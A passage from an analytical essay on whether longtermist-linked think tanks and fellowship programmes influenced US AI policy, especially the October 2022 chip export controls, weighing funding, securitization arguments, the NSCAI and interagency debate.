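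| Who paid | Open Philanthropy | Georgetown, with monthly reimbursement from the government | Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia gave about 35 per cent, and foundations, nonprofits and individuals gave the rest. |
| Who directed the work | The host organisation | The White House | The senator or committee |

The companies had the more obvious financial conflict, because the fellows' offices might write laws that affected the companies' profits. Stretton compared the arrangement to banks paying for staff on the Banking Committee. Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic gave Open Philanthropy's critics a similar but less direct argument. Open Philanthropy is more open to criticism over selection, because it looked for people who shared its priorities, whereas AAAS said that it kept the companies out of choosing both fellows and offices.

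The programmes also overlap. Horizon gave AAAS $150,000 for its AI fellowship, money that Zwetsloot described as leftover general funds. It has also given $240,000 to TechCongress, another fellowship programme, and $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Heinrich and Rounds had fellows from both Open Philanthropy and AAAS. If either senator's position on AI changed that year, the presence of a fellow would not show whether a donor was responsible, or which one.

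Congress accepts this help partly because it has little technical expertise of its own. It closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and one Senate aide told Bordelon that offices were "woefully underfunded and understaffed". Travis Moore founded TechCongress after working for a congressman who needed a position on a complicated cybersecurity bill. Nobody in Congress could answer Moore's questions, so he had to ask a big technology company, which made him uncomfortable.

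Without outside fellows, some offices would hire their own experts if they had the money. Others would leave the work undone or rely on lobbyists, who have other ways to reach staff. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, June 2026) reported that an industry nonprofit had flown a dozen congressional aides to Austin, where they met executives and lobbyists from companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws.

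Fellowships also have a drawback even without a conflict of interest. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, pointed out that fellows usually leave within a year or two, so offices keep losing the knowledge they gain. Moore said that two-thirds of TechCongress fellows would like to stay in Congress but fewer than a third can. Horizon says that more than 90 per cent of its alumni have moved into full-time jobs in policy or government, though that includes jobs outside Congress. When more fellows stay on, offices lose less knowledge, but the organisation that selected the fellows also has a longer-lasting effect on who works in government.

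### What a placement can prove

A placement can prove at most that someone had the opportunity to influence a policy, and only if a critic shows that the person was in the right office before the decision and worked on the subject. The title "AI fellow" is not enough, since Horizon's fellows have also worked on biotechnology and, in one case, on the government's programme of free COVID tests and masks.

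Two of Horizon's profiles, which the Examiner cites, meet much of this standard for export controls in general. One fellow did work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The other worked at BIS, the agency that administers the controls, and studied how they might reduce combined risks from AI and biotechnology. Both received offers to stay in government. But studying export controls is normal work at BIS, whoever pays the salary, and a committee that already supports them will ask its staff to help.

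In August 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. He had hosted a Horizon fellow. While the fellow was there, his office worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's on letters about Nvidia's relationship with China. The Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill, but Banks's office didn't respond.

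The fellow may have proposed the bill, drafted a bill that Banks had already decided on, or had nothing to do with it. The way Horizon matches fellows with hosts makes it hard to tell. A senator who is worried about China has good reason to choose a fellow who knows about chips, and a fellow who supports export controls has good reason to choose that senator. They would probably agree before the fellow started work, so their agreement afterwards is only weak evidence that the fellow influenced the senator.

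Agreement doesn't rule out the kind of subsidy to allies that Hall and Deardorff describe. If a fellow wrote the bill and no one else in Banks's office could have, it might not have been written without the fellow. Drafts, emails and a list of the other staff available would help settle this, but they are hard to get because the Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover Congress. IPA agreements are easier to obtain, and OPM says they should state the goals of the assignment, but goals written at the start don't show what the person went on to do.

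A critic also has to ask what would have happened without the placement. Zwetsloot said that he started the Horizon fellowship because technical experts with no policy experience struggled to get into government, and even CSET found them risky to hire. If he is right, some fellows would not have reached their posts without Horizon, which supports the critic's case. But their hosts might have found other people with similar views, who might have given the same advice.

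Buchanan was already running a research project at Georgetown, so the White House might have recruited him even without the IPA. The documents show who hired him, who paid and what he was supposed to work on. The Examiner did not report any document showing that a decision would have been different without him.

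## Who made AI a national-security issue

In 2024 Jacob Davis argued in Jacobin that the most dangerous thing effective altruism had done was to escalate economic hostility towards China. His complaint would still apply even if no longtermist had helped to write the chip controls. If people from CSET and similar institutes persuaded Washington that Chinese AI threatened the United States, they made the controls easier to justify, whoever drafted them.

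Dates are a good way to test this, because longtermists cannot have created a fear that officials already had. But officials have feared several things about AI, and longtermists contributed much more to some of these fears than to others.

### How an issue becomes a matter of security

In a 1998 book, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde explained how politicians turn an ordinary issue into a matter of survival, a process they called securitization. As *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) describes it, a speaker with authority claims that a threat endangers the existence of something people value, such as their nation, and calls for measures outside normal politics. An audience then accepts or rejects the case. According to *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), the speech is only a "securitizing move" until an audience, such as the public or a legislature,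 accepts it and tolerates the measures.

Securitization theory does not show whether a threat is real. A government that warns of an invasion is securitizing its neighbour even if the neighbour has already sent its tanks. Critics who describe American AI policy as securitization therefore need other evidence that officials exaggerated the danger.

In October 2022, the thing under threat was the United States and its military lead. The relevant audience was the officials who could approve the new controls, since few members of the public knew about the controls. The exceptional measure was a near-ban on selling a class of commercial chips to anyone in China.

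That measure was less unusual by Cold War standards. Tarun Chhabra coordinated technology and national-security policy on Biden's National Security Council and later joined Anthropic. In *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, a September 2025 ChinaTalk interview, he recalled CoCom, the committee through which Western countries limited exports to the Soviet bloc. He said that CoCom's members did not try to keep the Soviets just two generations behind, and that this idea became popular only after the Soviet Union collapsed and America no longer had an enemy of comparable size.

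The audience's existing beliefs also matter. *High vs. Low AGI* argues that rivalry with China had already made Americans receptive to export controls, investment restrictions and visa limits. European companies had done good business in China, which made European audiences harder to convince. If that is right, a think tank could give the same speech in Washington and Brussels and change policy only in Washington.

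### The Pentagon, Beijing and the technology companies

The Pentagon's interest in AI is older than CSET. In November 2014 Defence Secretary Chuck Hagel announced what became the Third Offset Strategy. In the first two offsets, the United States relied on nuclear weapons and then precision-guided weapons to make up for the Soviet Union's larger forces. By 2014 China and Russia had precision weapons too, so the Pentagon hoped to stay ahead with robotics, autonomous systems and AI. Robert Work, the deputy secretary who led the effort, also set up Project Maven in April 2017 to analyse drone footage with AI.

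China's State Council published its own AI plan that July, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to this plan. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described the United States as "at the precipice of another defining moment in history" in a sponsored magazine article. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

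In 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. A critic could count this as longtermist influence, because Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI that year. But one of the officials concluded that Altman was using the story as a sales pitch.

Transformer depends on Coefficient Giving's money, so its writers have a reason to prefer an account in which industry started the race. But they also name CSET, RAND and Open Philanthropy among the groups that appear to have shaped Biden's policy, and much of their case against the companies rests on public statements that anyone can check.

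The Chinese government was also presenting AI as a security matter to its own people. Zeng (2021) argues in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* that it did so to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public, and that old anxieties about technology and the regime's survival made this easier. American officials could have known that Beijing considered AI strategic without hearing it from a think tank.

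Congress created the NSCAI in August 2018, five months before Open Philanthropy made the grant that launched CSET. So the broadest version of the critics' claim, that CSET and the institutes around it first made AI a security issue in Washington, fails a hoop test.

Jason Matheny's role complicates this, because he ran the intelligence agency IARPA from 2015, long before founding CSET. In July 2017 Greg Allen and Taniel Chan completed a Harvard study for Matheny, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*. According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, Allen and Chan expected AI to revolutionise national security and thought governments would consider extraordinary measures like those of the early nuclear age. This is close to a textbook securitizing move, and critics place Matheny at the centre of the network. But the study appeared in the same month as China's plan and nearly three years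 after Hagel's announcement, so it could have strengthened the Pentagon's view but not created it.

### The commission's mandate and members

Congress already saw AI partly as a competition between countries when it created the NSCAI. According to the *Preface* to the NSCAI's final report, the law required the commissioners to consider national competitiveness and ways to sustain a technological advantage, as well as ethics and the risks of military use. Klare wrote in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (2021) that people had from the start seen the commission's work as essential to American leadership in a struggle with rivals to weaponise AI.

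Members of Congress from both parties nominated 12 of the 15 commissioners, and Trump's defence and commerce secretaries nominated the other three, according to a list published by NSCAI. Eric Schmidt was chair, and Work, who had led the Third Offset, was vice chair. Richard Burr, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, nominated Matheny, the only commissioner from CSET.

Technology companies had more seats. Safra Catz ran Oracle, Andy Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, and Eric Horvitz and Andrew Moore held senior posts at Microsoft and Google. In December 2022 those four companies shared a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. The industry had at least as clear an interest as the longtermists in telling the Pentagon to buy more AI, though the contract doesn't show that the executives wrote the report to win business.

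One commissioner out of 15 can still have a lot of influence if the others know less about a subject. The NSCAI left unusually good records for checking whether this happened. It posted more than 700 pages of drafts, released over 2,500 pages in response to freedom of information requests, and streamed about 15 hours of its deliberations. A researcher could look for passages that changed after Matheny or CSET contributed. Such changes would be much better evidence of influence than Matheny's membership of the commission.

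### What the commission feared

The commission delivered its final report in March 2021. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work told Congress and the president that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They feared that AI tools would be "weapons of first resort" in future conflicts and took seriously China's ambition to overtake the United States within a decade. They also described a competition of values, in which China's surveillance of its own people set a "chilling precedent".

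Schmidt and Work's main worry about chips was supply, because a single plant, 110 miles across the water from China, made the vast majority of the most advanced ones. They wanted the government to spend perhaps $35 billion on domestic chipmaking and another $40 billion on AI research. They did not mention human extinction or the distant future.

The commissioners also did not want a complete break with China. In a draft from January 2021, NSCAI warned that cutting technology ties that benefited basic research and American companies would be counterproductive. It preferred "targeted tools like export controls and investment screening".

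In the opening sections of the same draft, the commissioners cited an early CSET paper, from December 2019, for figures on foreign students who turned down American universities, and another for trends in AI investment. They based their account of China's ambitions and methods on the 2017 plan itself and work from several other institutes, including Harvard's Belfer Center and the Center for a New American Security. CSET's researchers published proposals to restrict chip exports, but in these passages they mostly supplied statistics for an argument about China that other people had already made.

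A left-wing critique published at the time, The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race*, similarly said the report bolstered a view of the rivalry that was already common among senior policymakers in both parties.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compared the commission's language with that of President Biden's 2023 executive order. The comparison was part of a study of 25 texts by government bodies, technical experts and news organisations. They labelled passages by topic and counted the labels:

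| Share of all labels in the text | NSCAI report | 2023 executive order |
|---|---|---|
| Militarization | 10.67% | 1.60% |
| Regulation | 3.34% | 20.32% |

They also counted 696 references to China in the commission's report. They date the report to 2019, but the high count suggests they used the much longer final report from 2021.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call the commission's approach threat-based, because the commission named an enemy and demanded urgent action. They call the executive order risk-based, because it was meant to manage many possible harms through ordinary regulation. If longtermists had brought the talk of enemies to Washington, one might expect the order to be the more hawkish text, since the network had former colleagues in the White House by 2023. But Congress had asked the commission about defence, which alone could explain much of the difference.

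### Three arguments about AI and security

Longtermists make at least three arguments about AI and China, and these lead to different policies. Critics often write as though there were only one.

| Argument | What is under threat | What it recommends | Connection with longtermism |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is a military tool. | American forces and allies | Use AI in the armed forces and keep key technology from China's. | None |
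| AI could give one country a lasting advantage. | The nation, or democracy in general | Get ahead of China and stay there. | Strong, if the advantage would be permanent |
| AI could endanger everyone. | Humanity | Agree limits with rivals. | Close, though people can accept it for other reasons |

In October 2022 officials relied on the military argument, which comes from the Third Offset. Chhabra told ChinaTalk that the easiest point for people to understand at the time was that computers with these chips model nuclear explosions and help design weapons. Chhabra then conceded that this work uses too few chips for export controls to really affect it. The interviewer, Jordan Schneider, put its share at 2 per cent at most. Chhabra said the development of language models was a "big focus" in 2022.

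This supports the critics on one point, that the argument easiest to explain in public was not the main reason for at least some officials. It does not show what those officials feared from language models. The fear could have been anything from better cyberattacks to a permanent Chinese dictatorship. Chhabra was also speaking three years later, as an employee of a company that makes language models and supports the controls.

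The argument about lasting advantage has a weak version that doesn't come from longtermism. Governments have always wanted better technology than their rivals, and Vladimir Putin told Russian students in September 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. The NSCAI's draft included a commercial version, in which a company with more data can build a better product, attract more users and collect still more data, until a few companies dominate. If those companies are Chinese, Beijing gains power over every country that depends on them.

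In the strong version, the first country to build AGI gains a lead that no one can reverse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, called this a decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* finds the same idea in recent calls for a large American AI project, and argues against such a project. Longtermists did a great deal to develop this version, which fits their concern with permanent changes.

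The timing of the strong version is awkward for Davis. Transformer reports that ideas about imminent AGI and decisive advantage became popular in Washington after ChatGPT's release, a month after the chip controls. The same article says that fear of another country reaching AGI first partly drove the controls, but it cites no document from 2022 for this. A memo from that year making that argument would strengthen Davis's case considerably.

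The third argument supports cooperation. *Existential security* (Sears, 2020) proposed a security policy that would protect humankind instead of any one nation, partly through mutual restraint. Most of the technical experts and organisations that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied also presented AI as a danger to humanity. They included a group of scientists who met in Oxford, Beijing and Venice and called for international governance. The main exceptions were Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and the conservative agenda Project 2025. Both treated China as the threat.

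### Early warnings about the race

Some of the first people to object to talk of an AI race worked on existential risk. In November 2017, more than a year before CSET opened, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote a paper about such talk. Ó hÉigeartaigh was executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and Cave was executive director of a sister centre, according to CSER's *Best Paper Award*. The paper won a best paper award at a major AI ethics conference.

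Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the rhetoric of a race from an actual race and thought both were dangerous. Developers who believe they are racing may cut corners on safety, and governments may become more likely to fight. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that the competition had some real basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced ambitious goals. But they wanted researchers to describe AI in ways that would encourage countries to work together.

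Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further, and calls the race towards a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". Transformer's article, which draws on a paper he co-wrote, gives some of the reasons. China's main AI strategy aims to spread useful applications through the economy and does not mention AGI. Its government has made no concerted attempt to centralise compute, as a state-led AGI project would require. The heads of several Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI, but they invest far less than their American rivals. This is evidence against a Chinese race to AGI, but it doesn't affect the argument that China's army would use American chips.

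Open Philanthropy expressed a similar fear of arms races when it launched CSET, so the Cambridge authors were not alone. Their warnings show that a person can oppose confrontation because they take existential risk very seriously, but not what people at CSET, the institute Davis accuses, believed.

CSET researchers sometimes argued for both cooperation and restriction. Davis pointed out in Jacobin that in March 2021 Saif Khan, then at CSET, advised the Senate to work with China to build confidence and avoid "races to the bottom". In the same testimony, Khan recommended tight controls on technology exports to human rights abusers such as China. Davis called this paradoxical. The two policies are compatible if the controls stay narrow, but officials in Beijing might understandably notice only the controls.

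### Safety arguments with hawkish conclusions

Critics can reply that good intentions matter little if officials use warnings about AI to justify an arms race. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) treats talk of existential risk as a securitizing move, because it mobilizes political attention, authority and resources. The person giving the warning does not control where those resources go. A scientist may warn an official that AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons, hoping for a treaty, but the official, whose job is to defend the United States, may decide that the country should develop it first.

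Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe a similar pattern in Sears's later work, in which attempts to protect humanity as a whole tend to fail when great powers put their own security first. A possible example came in 2024, when a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up AGI development.

Measures that a country takes out of fear of its rivals can also protect everyone. If the United States makes its companies guard their most advanced models against Chinese spies, the models will also be harder for terrorists to steal. The United States gave up its biological weapons partly to keep the technology from its enemies, and countries negotiated a treaty to ban them only later. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the results depend mainly on how governments describe the threat and what they do about it.

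Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have used existential risk and a supposed arms race with China to speed up the military's adoption of AI. They compare this with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped to build the first atomic bombs and later developed methods for deciding how safe nuclear power should be. Starr suggested a maximum of about 100 deaths a year per million people, and thought that elected representatives and regulators, not engineers, should decide what risks a society accepts. No such limit exists for AI, so Khlaaf and West think the people who build AI are setting their own.

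Armies may well be adopting AI before anyone can show it is reliable enough. But Khlaaf and West put companies and safety groups into one category, "AI technologists", which makes it hard to tell how much of the blame belongs to longtermists. A company that sells AI to the Pentagon has an obvious reason to talk about China, but a nonprofit that wants AI to develop more slowly has one only if it thinks policymakers will listen to nothing else. Samm Sacks, who studies China at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

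Some people with roots in AI safety have made the hawkish case openly. Aschenbrenner argued in a 2024 essay that "the free world's very survival" depended on beating China to AGI, then started an investment fund that stood to gain from the AI building boom. In an essay the same year, Dario Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies build powerful AI quickly, deny its rivals key chips, and then offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits if they became democracies. He credited this "entente strategy" to a RAND draft. Both essays use the strong version of the argument about lasting advantage, and they appeared long after the US chip export controls of October 2022.

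### *Superintelligence Strategy*

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang tried to combine all three arguments in a paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Wang ran Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor. That January, Wang had told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War".

Even so, the three authors advised against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. If America tried to gain permanent dominance, they expected China to sabotage the attempt, first with cyberattacks and perhaps eventually by bombing data centres. They expected America to do the same if China tried. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and hoped it would deter both sides. They also wanted governments to track advanced chips to keep them from terrorists,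 and to make more chips in America in case China invaded Taiwan.

This is a much more dangerous kind of restraint than Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had in mind. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells treat an attack on a rival's data centres as an extreme consequence of securitizing AI, whereas *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on the threat of such attacks to keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* supports the critics' view that safety advocates now help to make extraordinary measures sound reasonable. It offers little evidence about who first made AI a security issue, because Hendrycks was joining an argument that Schmidt had already been making for years.

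Other security specialists have begun to treat the race itself as a danger. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), contributors argue that traditional arms control would not work for AGI and propose alternatives, including a cartel that would separate military from civilian uses.

### The race without AI safety

The second Trump administration continued the rivalry but dropped the concern with safety. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety." The defence think tank NIPP (2026) describes an administration publicly committed to winning a technological race and willing to remove Biden's rules to go faster. The first line of the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan describes "a race to achieve global dominance".

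Technology companies have used the same language to oppose the regulation that many longtermists want. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents how thoroughly the major AI companies adopted this language in their submissions on the Action Plan. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission, according to Transformer, and cited the rivalry to support measures ranging from new data centres to looser copyright rules. When California was considering SB 1047 in 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website carrying a warning that the bill would let China take the lead.

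The idea of a race with China therefore had supporters before CSET existed, and kept them after officials stopped listening to AI safety advocates. But they disagree about chips. David Sacks argues that America wins when the world uses its technology, and would rather have Chinese AI systems depend on American chips than give China a reason to make its own. Chhabra believes that China will learn to make its own chips whatever America does, and wants to deny it the best chips until then. Both want to beat China, so a general fear of China cannot explain why the Biden administration chose to withhold the chips.

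## The October 2022 chip controls as a worked case

The Biden administration inherited most of its tools from the first Trump administration, which had used them mainly against individual Chinese companies. In 2019 Trump's officials put Huawei on the Entity List, but many suppliers kept supplying it, arguing that goods shipped from outside the United States were not American exports. Gregory Allen, who studies AI and chips at CSIS, told the business magazine The Wire China that this had been "a humbling experience". In 2020 the administration used the foreign direct product rule to stop the Taiwanese company TSMC from making chips for Huawei with American equipment.

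Trump's officials also put SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, on the Entity List and pressed the Netherlands to restrict the Dutch company ASML. ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to mass-produce the most advanced chips. In 2019 the Dutch government decided not to renew ASML's licence to ship the machines to China.

The measures against Huawei and ASML began before CSET published its main proposals on chips, so US officials cannot have got the idea of such measures from those papers. But Trump's officials had targeted only two companies and one type of machine, while the October 2022 controls restricted a whole class of chips for every buyer in China.

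### What CSET and the NSCAI proposed

In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (April 2020), CSET's Saif Khan and the longtermist Carrick Flynn proposed a way to keep China from making advanced chips. They pointed out that equipment can account for 80 per cent of the cost of a chip factory. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands had more than 90 per cent of the equipment market, and China about 2 per cent. Khan and Flynn estimated that if the three countries stopped selling equipment to China, its share of the world's chipmaking capacity would fall from 15.2 to 10.6 per cent, or from 3 to 0.2 per cent when adjusted for chip quality.

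They thought democracies should keep selling China the chips themselves for peaceful commercial use and refuse sales only to the military and the surveillance state. If commercial sales stopped, they reasoned, Chinese customers would turn to Chinese factories and the democracies would lose their leverage as suppliers.

*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan 2021), a longer CSET paper published that January, kept this distinction. Chinese customers were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, and the paper warned that broad limits on those sales could "severely and irreparably harm" the American industry. It also advised against imposing controls without the other producing countries.

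One short proposal in the paper came closer to what the government later did. Khan suggested sellers should report who buys the chips used to train cutting-edge AI. Governments could then block sales to buyers who used the chips for military purposes, or who developed AI so unsafely that rivals might neglect safety too. Khan noted that the United States could do this alone with the foreign direct product rule.

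The NSCAI also recommended export controls in its final report of March 2021, and wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips. Chris McGuire, who led its research, told The Wire China that the commission had noticed a chokepoint in the supply chain, and that Trump's officials had shown the government had the legal tools to use it. Other people were looking at the same chokepoint. *The Art of Balancing Economic and National Security* (Layton 2020), written for a group called China Tech Threat, reviewed the controls on chipmaking equipment three months before Khan's longer paper.

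### From proposals to a plan

Several of these analysts joined the Biden administration. The Wire China reports that, as early as the transition, they had instructions to begin work on controls for chipmaking equipment, but it does not say who gave the instructions. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, backed the work, and the analysts extended the plan to cover AI chips.

The best evidence of what each of them did comes from The Wire China's 2025 interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, and from the Carnegie Endowment's *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy* (March 2026).

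- **Jason Matheny**, CSET's founding director, oversaw technology policy for both the National Security Council (NSC) and the White House science office. Matheny left in June 2022, when the plan was ready but the rule was still four months away.
- **Tarun Chhabra**, also from CSET, led the NSC's technology staff. Several former officials call Chhabra a key architect of the policy, who got the commerce, defence, energy and state departments to cooperate.
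- **Saif Khan** joined the NSC in April 2021, according to Davis. The Wire China says that Khan helped to design the controls.
- **Ben Buchanan**, who came to the White House on loan from Georgetown, had co-written CSET reports on the subject. The Wire China lists Buchanan with the others but does not describe a particular contribution to the rule.
- **Chris McGuire** worked with Chhabra and the NSC's international economics team to find the chokepoints in the supply chain and the legal means of using them.

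McGuire is the hardest to classify. The Carnegie Endowment says the State Department had lent McGuire to the NSCAI, though The Wire China's wording could suggest that McGuire came from CSET. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* says McGuire spent ten years as a civil servant at the State Department. If McGuire had no tie to CSET, that would show the administration had other people who could do this work, so a critic who counts McGuire as a longtermist needs evidence beyond McGuire's having worked with Chhabra.

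By the summer of 2021 the NSC's technology staff had set out their approach in a strategy paper, and the Principals Committee, the NSC's cabinet-level group, approved it. By the end of the year the staff had an initial plan for the first controls. They had consulted the Pentagon, which feared that China's army was catching up, and used informal contacts at leading AI companies.

### Why two generations was no longer enough

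The technology staff believed that AI systems become more capable as developers train them with more compute, and that the effect compounds over time. They therefore expected even small restrictions to have large long-run effects if imposed near the start of that growth. Suppose American and Chinese developers start with equal compute, but the Americans increase theirs fourfold each year while controls hold the Chinese to a twofold increase. The Americans would have twice as much compute as the Chinese after one year and 16 times as much after four.

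This argument also changed how officials thought about older chips. Under the previous approach, known as "n-2", they tried to keep China two generations behind. If each generation doubles a chip's speed, the chips China can buy are a quarter as fast as the newest ones. But a developer can link four of them to get the compute of one new chip. That costs more in chips and electricity, though a government that considers AI strategic may be willing to pay.

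This approach also keeps China's disadvantage constant, because each new American chip allows China to buy a better one. With a fixed speed limit, China would need 32 permitted chips to match one new chip after five generations, and 1,024 after ten. In practice, chips lose some of their power when they work together, particularly if they exchange data slowly, which helps explain the October 2022 threshold for connection speed.

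Sullivan announced the new aim on 16 September 2022, at a conference held by a Washington think tank. He said that staying "a couple of generations ahead" was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible". This already went beyond the NSCAI's target of two generations, although the commission had called that a minimum.

Some of the compute argument came from CSET. Davis traces it to an article in which Buchanan described data, algorithms and compute as an "AI triad" and gave compute priority. But Davis acknowledges that investors had also bet on compute, and Nvidia's share price rose from $6 at the start of 2020 to $144 in early 2025. The technology staff could also have heard the argument from their contacts at AI companies. The idea was probably less common in the government than in Silicon Valley, so the network may have mattered mainly by bringing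 it into the White House.

### The opposition inside the government

According to the Carnegie Endowment, the departments agreed that some controls were necessary but disagreed about how strict they should be and whether they would work. The NSC, the Pentagon and the State and Energy departments wanted stricter controls than the Commerce Department, the US Trade Representative and especially the Treasury.

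Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, preferred to keep China dependent on American technology. Treasury officials expected China to catch up whatever the United States did. They reasoned that the United States would have more leverage in negotiations over AI if China still relied on American chips, and that a ban would encourage China to build its own industry. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had similar doubts.

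Research by CSET and the NSCAI indicated that China would struggle to make advanced chips because it lacked the expertise to build the equipment needed to make them, which relied on American technology. If the United States withheld both chips and equipment, China could not easily make its own replacements. But the Carnegie Endowment does not report that this research persuaded Biden or anyone at the Treasury.

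Khan's published advice also supported part of the Treasury's case. Khan and the Treasury both wanted China to keep buying American chips for civilian use and worried that a ban would help Chinese chipmakers. They differed over chipmaking equipment, on which Khan wanted strict controls.

Biden sided with the NSC. He thought it common sense not to give China technology that could endanger American lives. He also asked for narrow controls and told his staff to "use a scalpel". But four people with knowledge of his instructions told The Wire China that he said to "go for the jugular" in competing with China more generally.

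Chip companies objected too. One NSC official described lobbying by firms such as Nvidia as a "scorched-earth campaign". Some of this lobbying probably came after the first rule, because The Wire China says the rule caught Nvidia off guard. The Carnegie Endowment says chipmaking equipment companies were generally more supportive, but The Wire China reports that the three largest American ones complained that the rule put them at a disadvantage against foreign rivals. The opposition slowed the decision, and officials settled on a cautious first round that they would update every year.

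### Why October 2022

US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan on 2 August 2022. China responded by sending warships and almost 200 aircraft towards the island and firing missiles into the surrounding waters. One official told the Carnegie Endowment that Beijing's reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger" on the controls. A former official gave The Wire China a similar account but said the controls were not a direct response to China's military exercises.

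Officials also wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's most powerful chip, the H100, which was about to enter full production. Talks with Japan and the Netherlands, which US officials hoped would join the controls, were moving slowly. On 26 August the administration privately told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H100 and the older A100 to China and Russia. The restrictions became public on 1 September. Chhabra discussed competition with China at an event on 30 September, recorded in Brookings' *Global China* (2022), and BIS issued the full rule a week later.

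The accounts differ on when the president decided. The Wire China says Biden had approved the controls by early 2022. The Carnegie Endowment gives no such date, and says that industry lobbying and arguments between departments slowed the final decision. Both could be right if Biden approved the policy in principle and the departments went on arguing about the details. The timing affects how much weight to give to Taiwan. Pelosi's visit there in August could have affected whether Biden acted at all if the decision was still open, but only the date and the details if he had approved the controls by early 2022.

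Earlier accounts placed the origins of the controls much later. In October 2022 a New York Times article, republished by the NZ Herald, said that officials had shown executives an aggressive plan that spring and that the sanctions against Russia had given the effort momentum. The Wire China reports that the plans for China influenced the measures against Russia. Two people told the magazine that Sullivan asked at a Christmas party in 2021 why the United States should not do to Russia what it was already planning to do to China. The administration used the foreign direct product rule against Russia two months later.

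In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) described the rule as part of a review of China policy that its head, Alan Estevez, had announced in July 2022. The plan was already more than six months old by then. A researcher who relied on the press release could easily conclude that people who left in June, such as Matheny, played no part in the rule.

### How closely the rule followed CSET's advice

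Estevez explained the rule three weeks later in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022). The rule followed Khan's January 2021 paper on some points and departed from it on others.

| Issue | Khan's advice in January 2021 | The October 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment for advanced Chinese factories | Presume that licences should be denied. | The same |
| Factories in China owned by allied companies | Consider exempting them. | Decide case by case. |
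| Advanced AI chips for civilian buyers | Permit sales unless the buyer is dangerous. | Presume that licences should be denied. |
| Chips made abroad with American technology | Use the foreign direct product rule sparingly. | Apply it to AI chips for anyone in China. |
| Allies | Act together. | Act first and persuade them afterwards. |

The rule differed most from Khan's advice in its treatment of civilian buyers. CSET's *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints* also recommended barring advanced equipment but only targeted controls on chips. If CSET's papers had dictated the rule, ordinary Chinese companies could still have bought the best AI chips. But Khan and Chhabra may have changed their minds in government, where they had intelligence reports and contacts at AI companies. The papers show what they thought in early 2021, before the plan existed.

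The rule affected every buyer in China, but it was narrow in that it covered only the most powerful chips. Estevez stressed that China could still make simpler ones for washing machines and airbags. Khan's warning about damage to the American industry concerned much broader limits on chip sales. People with technical knowledge may have helped to keep the rule narrow, since officials without that knowledge might have restricted many more products to be safe.

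Khan also wrote that if the United States controlled its own equipment, it would have "skin in the game" and the Dutch and Japanese would be more likely to cooperate. Estevez used the same phrase to explain why Washington had acted first. This is weak evidence of text reuse, because the phrase is common and Estevez said that foreign governments kept asking the United States to show it had skin in the game.

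### The case for CSET's influence

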